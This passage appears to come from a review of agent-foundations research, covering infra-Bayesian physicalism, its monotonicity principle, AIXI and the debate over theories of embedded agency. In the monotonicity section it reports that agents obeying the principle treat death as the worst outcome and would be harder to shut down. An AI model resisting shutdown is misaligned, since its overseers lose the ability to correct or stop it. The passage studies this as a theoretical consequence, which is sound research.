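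For a selfish agent, the relevant program is its own. Kosoy and Appel look at every history on which the world runs the agent, find the highest loss each could still lead to, and take the lowest of these as the agent's loss. If one copy lives to the end with a loss of 0.3 and another with a loss of 0.8, the agent's loss is 0.3. If the only copy dies halfway through, when its history could still have led to losses between 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.9.

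An agent can also care about things it never observes. An agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life needs a loss that depends on whether the world runs the programs that compute how a patch of grid containing gliders develops. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and a loss that depends on whether the world runs that theory's calculations for a history with many diamonds. Arbital's imaginary agent ignored real diamonds after learning that atoms have parts, because it had only one format for describing the world. A physicalist agent can learn a new physics without redefining its goal.

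A physicalist agent has to accept that a simulated diamond is as good as a real one. Filan asked about a quantum world containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that such an agent can't prefer one to the other if they run the same computations. Some philosophers would welcome this, but most people who want a diamond want a physical one. There is also a technical problem, because any theory simple enough to define diamonds will describe our world only roughly. Kosoy and Appel propose to leave the missing details to Knightian uncertainty, but they don't know how to treat a theory that involves chance.

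A practical advantage is that all physicalist agents state their goals in the same terms. Cartesian agents with different sensors and motors have goals about different things, so it isn't obvious what it means for two of them to want the same outcome. Two physicalist agents want the same outcome if they have the same loss function. Kosoy's proposal for aligning AI with its users, physicalist superimitation, builds on this theory.

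### The monotonicity principle

The transform can show that a world runs a program but never that it doesn't. World B, for example, allowed triples in which the program runs although the bit is always 0. This is deliberate, because any description of the physical world might leave out some finer detail in which a computation is going on. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a level of reality below quantum fields that happens to encode large numbers of suffering people.

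As a result, only certain loss functions have any effect. If $\alpha$ is contained in $\alpha'$, the world reveals at least as much about computations under $\alpha$ as under $\alpha'$. The monotonicity principle requires that

$$\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha').$$

Running more computations can never increase the loss. If designers choose a loss function that violates this rule, the agent behaves as if they had chosen one that obeys it, with each $L(y,\alpha')$ replaced by the maximum of $L(y,\alpha)$ over all $\alpha\subseteq\alpha'$.

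Suppose an agent's action decides between World A, which runs a certain program, and World B, which may or may not run it. If the program simulates a person having a good time, the loss is 0 if the world runs it and 1 if it doesn't. The worst-case loss is 0 in World A and 1 in World B, so the agent chooses A. If the program instead simulates a person in agony, the losses are reversed. The worst-case loss is then 1 in both worlds, because World A runs the program and World B might, so the agent has no reason to avoid A.

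An agent like this can't want any computation not to run. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and an additional copy of itself is never bad, however miserable the copy. Kosoy and Appel note that this would make such an agent harder to shut down. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering does no harm. Most people disagree, because they can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing.

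Kosoy and Appel offered four replies to the objection. They found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but people are not perfect physicalists. Humanity took centuries to stop treating its own minds as special, so describing people may require a separate theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist world. They also suggested that the formalism may be wrong. Their third reply was that nobody can be certain death is the end, because nobody has experienced their own death before. Someone who prefers death to torture may therefore be giving some weight to an afterlife. Finally, they suggested accepting the principle and its consequences. The afterlife reply seems the weakest, since many people who are sure that death is final still think some lives are worse than death.

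They also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that learned its user's values and applied them in a form that obeys the principle would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but by the time it faced that choice, a great deal would already have gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. One exception is an AI serving several people, which might give Alice a world of her own in which terrible things happen to Bob. But the principle could also matter in ordinary use, because an AI that planned by simulating people in detail would have no reason to avoid simulations in which they suffered.

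Kosoy later sketched an agent that treats its user, but not itself, as special. Its hypotheses include a bridge rule for the user's actions and observations, and its losses can depend on these without obeying the principle. The agent then has the usual problems with bridge rules. For example, it might believe that the user is in a simulation. Kosoy doesn't count this as a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing.

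### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one. The paper is not an independent test of the theory, because its author is married to Kosoy and credits her with all the mathematics.

The conservative transform keeps only those contributions to the original transform in which the physical world gives as little information about computations as the hypothesis permits. It then adds whatever is needed to make the result a valid set of beliefs. For instance, if the physical state leaves several outputs open, each of them must remain possible. In World A nothing changes, because the program already ran in every permitted triple. In World B only the triples that leave both outputs open remain, so the program definitely doesn't run. The agent that wants to prevent the agony now expects a loss of 1 in World A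 and 0 in World B, so it chooses B. Selfish agents with several copies also no longer have to judge their situation by the copy that is best off.

The new definition has some attractive properties. For example, if one program runs only when another outputs 0, the world must be running the other program too, at least in part. But the definition gives up a property of the original transform, that learning more never brings back a possibility the agent had already excluded. If there is only one physical state and a program can output 1 or 2, an agent with no information about the program concludes that the world doesn't run it, because the state is compatible with either output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the world does run it.

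So the conservative transform treats ignorance of any connection between a computation and the world as proof that there is none. This is convenient for an agent that wants to prevent suffering, but it could make the agent overconfident. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle contains some truth about learning, because an agent can find out that a program is running but can't become confident that one isn't.

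### Learning without touching the anvil

Kosoy and Appel did not prove in 2021 that a physicalist agent learns anything. They expected that, at least when some experiment reveals which hypothesis is true without any loss to the agent, the agent would do about as well as if it had known from the start. Most experiments on the physical world do not meet this condition. Some actions are traps, which do permanent damage before the agent can learn from them, and no agent can safely find out everything about a world that contains traps.

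Kosoy has since proposed that the agent should be guaranteed to learn mathematics instead. The agent starts with a fixed prior about the physical world, which may depend on what programs output, and a list of hypotheses about those outputs. It has three parts. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer. The Learner chooses what the Simulator runs, analyzes the results, and at the end of a training period writes a program for the Controller. The Controller then runs this program and interacts with the outside world.

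A robot of this kind could consider the anvil during training. The Learner might use the Simulator to roughly simulate several plans, find that those in which the anvil falls end badly, and write a program that avoids them. This puts nothing physical at risk, because the agent neither observes nor acts on the outside world until training is over. But the simulations are only as good as the prior, and if the prior is badly wrong about anvils, mathematics alone can't correct it.

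Kosoy's condition for a good Learner limits the difference between the agent's expected loss and that of the best policy available after each possible length of training. Averaged over all lengths up to $N$, this difference should be at most a small $\epsilon$ times the probability that the agent exists, and $\epsilon$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. The Learner may choose its simulations at random. If its choices were predictable, in the worst case the usual mathematical patterns could hold only in the simulations it ran.

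The condition ignores the side effects of training, such as the electricity the Simulator uses or any suffering inside its simulations. Kosoy says that unlimited experimentation would otherwise be impossible, and that one should judge an agent by its decisions and not by how it reaches them. But in Soares's Heating Up game, a Learner that searched for the answer next to the box would overheat the box and lose every prize, and Kosoy's condition would not count this against the Learner. The condition also assumes that the Simulator's reports are correct and that the Controller works as intended, so it gives the agent no guarantee against damage to either.

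This defines successful learning but gives no algorithm that achieves it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing connection with learning theory the biggest hole in the theory. Kosoy and Appel list other gaps. They had not settled on a natural simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, although Kosoy has suggested building one from random programs that can consult an unspecified oracle. They also had not extended the theory to infinitely many programs, for which Kosoy later proposed a new kind of mathematical space. Finally, they would like simple model worlds for studying physicalist agents, like reinforcement learning's standard test problems.

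### Quantum mechanics as a test case

The most developed application is to quantum mechanics. Quantum theory doesn't describe the world as being in one of a list of ordinary states, so it was unclear in 2021 how to write it as a physicalist hypothesis. Kosoy also saw quantum mechanics as a good test of the framework. If philosophers are confused about it because they don't understand how observers fit into the world, a correct theory of naturalized induction should remove the confusion.

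Quantum theory gives probabilities for the results of any single measurement, such as a particle's position or its momentum, but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't take place together. Kosoy's answer, as she described it to Filan, is a hypothesis in which every measurable quantity has a definite value, with the usual probabilities for each quantity taken separately. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated. Because of the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the world runs as few computations as possible. Kosoy believes that the bridge transform then yields the standard predictions, without the many branching worlds of some other interpretations. The account gives up locality, since distant values can be correlated in ways that no signal travelling at the speed of light could explain, but she thinks it is still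 compatible with special relativity.

In 2022 she had checked the details only for simple cases and called the work very preliminary. A later post, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, works through several examples. In some, the only programs considered are the agent's own responses to what it might see.

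## Whether researchers accept any proposal as a solution

Researchers have not agreed on a solution to naturalized induction. Kosoy claims more for her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, than other researchers claim for theirs, but she called it only her "best guess" in a review about a year after she and Appel published it. She had found no new problems with the theory by then, but she had made little progress on its open ones because she had spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits.

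She was most troubled by the objection that people's preferences seem to violate the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never want a computation not to run. Every answer she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. One reader defended the principle with an argument he or she admitted was speculative. Evolution gave our ancestors crude, powerful signals to avoid certain kinds of suffering, and a preference for death over torture may be a side effect of those signals that an ideal agent would not share. Even if this is right, it explains where the preference came from without showing that an AI should ignore it. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a version of the theory without the principle.

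Most of what Kosoy has posted since 2024 concerns learning theory, not physicalism. She now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small group that works on a mathematical theory of agents. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her request for money to hire a third researcher, describes that theory as unfinished. In it, she names physicalist superimitation, her alignment proposal based on physicalism, as one proposal the theory might eventually justify. The request raised no money on the funding site where she posted it.

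### Use by people other than the inventors

Reflective oracles have the best record of acceptance among researchers. Wyeth and Hutter, who did not invent them, wrote in April 2025 that reflective AIXI "neatly resolves" the difficulties they had found in joint AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles to show that their embedded agents can learn to predict themselves, and Kusum proved new theorems about the oracles in 2026. But these researchers are a small, connected group. Hutter is Wyeth's doctoral advisor, and Wyeth helped supervise Kusum. Wyeth and Hutter also endorse reflective AIXI only as an approach to embeddedness, not as a finished solution.

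Wyeth and Hutter's comparison of rival approaches omits infra-Bayesian physicalism, the most ambitious of them. They grouped it with updateless decision theory as a "more extreme" departure from AIXI and left both outside the scope of their paper. Wyeth has since praised Kosoy and Appel as among the few people who work directly on the general problem of agency and are very good at it, and he wants them to continue. This is a judgement about the researchers and falls well short of accepting their theory.

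Others have begun to use infra-Bayesianism, with mixed results. Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that learns simple tasks. Participants in SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, tried to develop a logic that Kosoy had sketched and fix its known faults. Kosoy gave them ideas and read their drafts, but they report in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* that they "fail to find something that works". The closest thing to a textbook is *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of forum posts that starts with ordinary reinforcement learning and generalizes it step by step.

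Some of the work has passed peer review. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented their results on reflective oracles at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016, and Garrabrant and colleagues presented the short version of their paper on logical induction at a conference on rationality and knowledge in 2017. Referees judge whether theorems are correct and worth publishing, but they do not have to decide whether a theorem about an agent with an oracle tells us how a physical machine should learn about the world it is in.

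### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations, the research area that includes naturalized induction, to 2013. In early 2017 it moved much of its effort to other technical research, which it scaled back in 2020, but it continued to work on embedded agency.

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, became increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. MIRI had turned to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of frontier AI.

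This puzzled some readers. One, commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), asked why an organization that wanted to buy time for research would not fund that research. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He personally thought it was good that the work existed. The leaders' doubt is a forecast about whether the work will be useful in time, so Soares could hold it even if he thought one of the theories was on the right track.

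The researchers then had trouble finding money. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members of the team and received only a small amount. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the team was "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

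In 2026 the team moved to Resolution, an alignment research organization. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. With the funding that Resolution describes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, their position is far more secure than it was in 2024.

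Gillen still recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best way to understand most of the team's motivation. He lists logical induction, reflective oracles, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as work to build on, but does not single out any as the solution. The projects he describes are about how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. These projects overlap with the problems in the 2018 survey, but he does not list naturalized induction by name. Gillen shares some of MIRI's pessimism. He expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

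Other recent descriptions of the field also treat the wider problem of embedded agency as open. LessWrong's reference page on the subject calls it "not a fully formalized research agenda". *The Plan* (2025), an update on a research program about how minds divide the world into concepts, says that progress on that question is necessary to become less confused about embedded agency.

### Whether there is a clean theory to find

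Researchers may lack an accepted solution because they have not yet found one, or because they are looking for the wrong kind of thing. Wyeth leans towards the second explanation. In *"We are confused about agency"* (February 2026), he criticized the title phrase, which people around MIRI often use to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. He was about 65% confident that "confused" was the wrong word. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share many powerful concepts for describing agents, and he thinks someone who studied them all could probably explain most of what needs explaining.

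Wyeth compares agency to life. Biology has general principles, such as evolution by natural selection, and general limits, such as those from thermodynamics, but nobody expects a single formula to cover its many particular mechanisms. He thinks expected utility theory works well for ideal agents and doubts that there is an equally clean theory for agents with limited computing power. If he is right, there may be no satisfying answer to the 2015 demand for a definition that is as exact as Solomonoff's but applies to a reasoner smaller than its world.

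One reader disagreed, saying that in their experience flaws in a theory usually suggest that a better one is waiting, as the problems of classical physics led to relativity. The reader added that the better theory should agree with the old one where the old one works. For example, a theory of agents with a computing limit $b$ should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as $b$ grows. Wyeth replied that this is a test any theory of limited agents would have to pass, not evidence that such a theory exists. The reader accepted the logic and said that the two of them started from different expectations.

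The biological comparison can also support the other side. Another reader pointed out that a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. That biologist lacked a concept fundamental to understanding life and had no way of knowing it was missing. Earlier still, someone who had learned Linnaeus's classification of species might have thought biology was in good order. Wyeth suspects that our understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but says he does not know the history well enough to be sure.

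Results in the field provide some evidence for both views. Logical induction derives many desirable properties from one short definition, which is the kind of theory Wyeth doubts we should expect. However, its algorithm is far too slow to use. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is fast, but small changes to the problem it solves make that problem NP-hard. If this is typical, a theory of efficient agents will have to deal with many special cases.

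Wyeth thinks the research should continue, but on particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how an AI could reliably allow people to correct it. Several readers disagreed with his choice of which problems to keep working on. One argued that it is hard to say anything lasting about whether an AI will accept correction without knowing which parts of its mind will survive when it modifies itself, and that knowing this requires a general understanding of minds.

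### Whether the boundary of an agent is real

A reader of Wyeth's post raised a more radical objection, that the problem is ill-posed. The reader argued that the separation between an agent and its surroundings comes from how we describe the world, like a border on a map. In this view, the agent is not in the physical world itself, so anyone who looks for it there will become confused.

Someone replied that by the same argument there would be no difference between a chair and the floor it stands on. The chemical bonds within the chair are much stronger and more numerous than those between the chair and the floor, and that difference exists however we describe it. Similarly, when two people argue online, far more information flows within each brain than between them through their comments. The first reader answered that anyone who measures bonds or information is already using a model, so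 the measurement cannot show that the separation exists independently of any model. But that applies to every measured fact, so it gives no special reason to distrust facts about agents.

Even if the boundary is real, it may not be sharp. Another reader asked Wyeth which items on a long list were agents. He accepted a dog, a nematode worm and the company Amazon, rejected evolution by natural selection, and called a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all. He said a Solomonoff inductor was "sort of" an agent. Wyeth regards agents as a cluster of things that learn and plan, with unclear cases at the edges, and does not think AI safety needs a precise definition.

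The vagueness of an agent's boundary matters more for some of the 2015 questions than for others. If there are several reasonable ways to draw the boundary, there may be several ways to locate an agent in a world, and we shouldn't expect a theory to find a single correct one. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames allow for this. But the question of how a reasoner should learn about a world too large for it to compute remains wherever we draw the boundary. A robot's computer is too small to simulate the planet it is on, whether or not we count the robot's arm as part of the agent.

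### Whether AIXI is good enough

In July 2026, Wyeth and a colleague launched AIXI Labs, an AI safety organization funded partly by a grant from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers study risks and safety measures in versions of AIXI, then try to apply the results to real systems. Wyeth provisionally takes what he calls the "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

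The founders' reasons for studying agents with no computing limits, such as AIXI, are partly practical. The standard theory of reinforcement learning often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it leaves out traps, which the founders consider central to safety. AIXI's environments include traps, so the founders can at least ask how a competent learner would behave near one. They think requiring provably efficient algorithms would be too restrictive, because AI has usually progressed by finding learned shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case.

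In the announcement, the founders do not treat embeddedness as solved. They believe that agents that keep learning over long periods become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but say this claim needs to be made more rigorous. The first open question they list is how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve. Another is how limits on computing power affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses. Both questions are close to what MIRI was asking in 2015. Even if Hutter is right that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, both remain open.

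The first reader to comment found it plausible that one can define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that real systems trained by the usual methods will do the same. AIXI maximizes reward, whereas the people who train AI systems use reward to signal the behaviour they want. They first train a system to predict large amounts of text, then reward it for its performance in short episodes, and they have a reason to keep doing so as long as this conveys what they want. On this view, AIXI may be an exact solution to a problem that AI developers are not trying to solve.

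A member of the lab told another reader that large language models are the best known approximation to AIXI, and that the lab is trying to develop a theory of what these models do. A language model could predict much as AIXI does but pursue different goals. Prediction is what matters for naturalized induction, and AIXI's hypotheses still leave out every world that contains AIXI.

### Whether anyone needs the theory

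Engineers may be able to build machines that understand their own place in the world without a theory of how the machines do it. Wyeth suspects that machine learning, on its current course, could produce an AI that improves itself with very little theory. He notes that self-improving systems designed from theory have tended to be less practical than those that engineers arrive at by trial and error. The anvil problem may also look less serious, because a system trained on human writing has plenty of evidence about what heavy objects do to computers, and it can learn that it runs on a computer without anyone writing a bridge hypothesis for it.

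People who work on agent foundations mostly accept that a system can learn a good model of itself, but they worry about how such a system will behave. Gillen argues that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have not yet seen and design for them, and that the field of AI lacks this ability. He wants to be able to ask precise questions about how a system will behave after it has learned a great deal, changed itself and dealt with other agents. One of Wyeth's readers made the same point using the example of a nuclear engineer, who can calculate a power plant's output and radiation before anyone builds it and can prepare for the ways it might fail. Designers cannot make such calculations for a system that has learned a good model of itself. They can test whether it avoids damage in the cases they think of, but they cannot yet explain why it does, or say whether it still will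 after it has rewritten part of its own code.

Wyeth thinks a general theory might not supply this either. An approximation to AIXI has a clear mathematical justification, but its builders soon can no longer interpret what it has learned. He concludes that safety depends less on understanding agents in general than on understanding one particular agent, which is a problem of communication between people and the system. He has also become more convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon, partly because his earlier views about the limits of language models led to poor predictions. He is moving from agent foundations to more direct work on safety.
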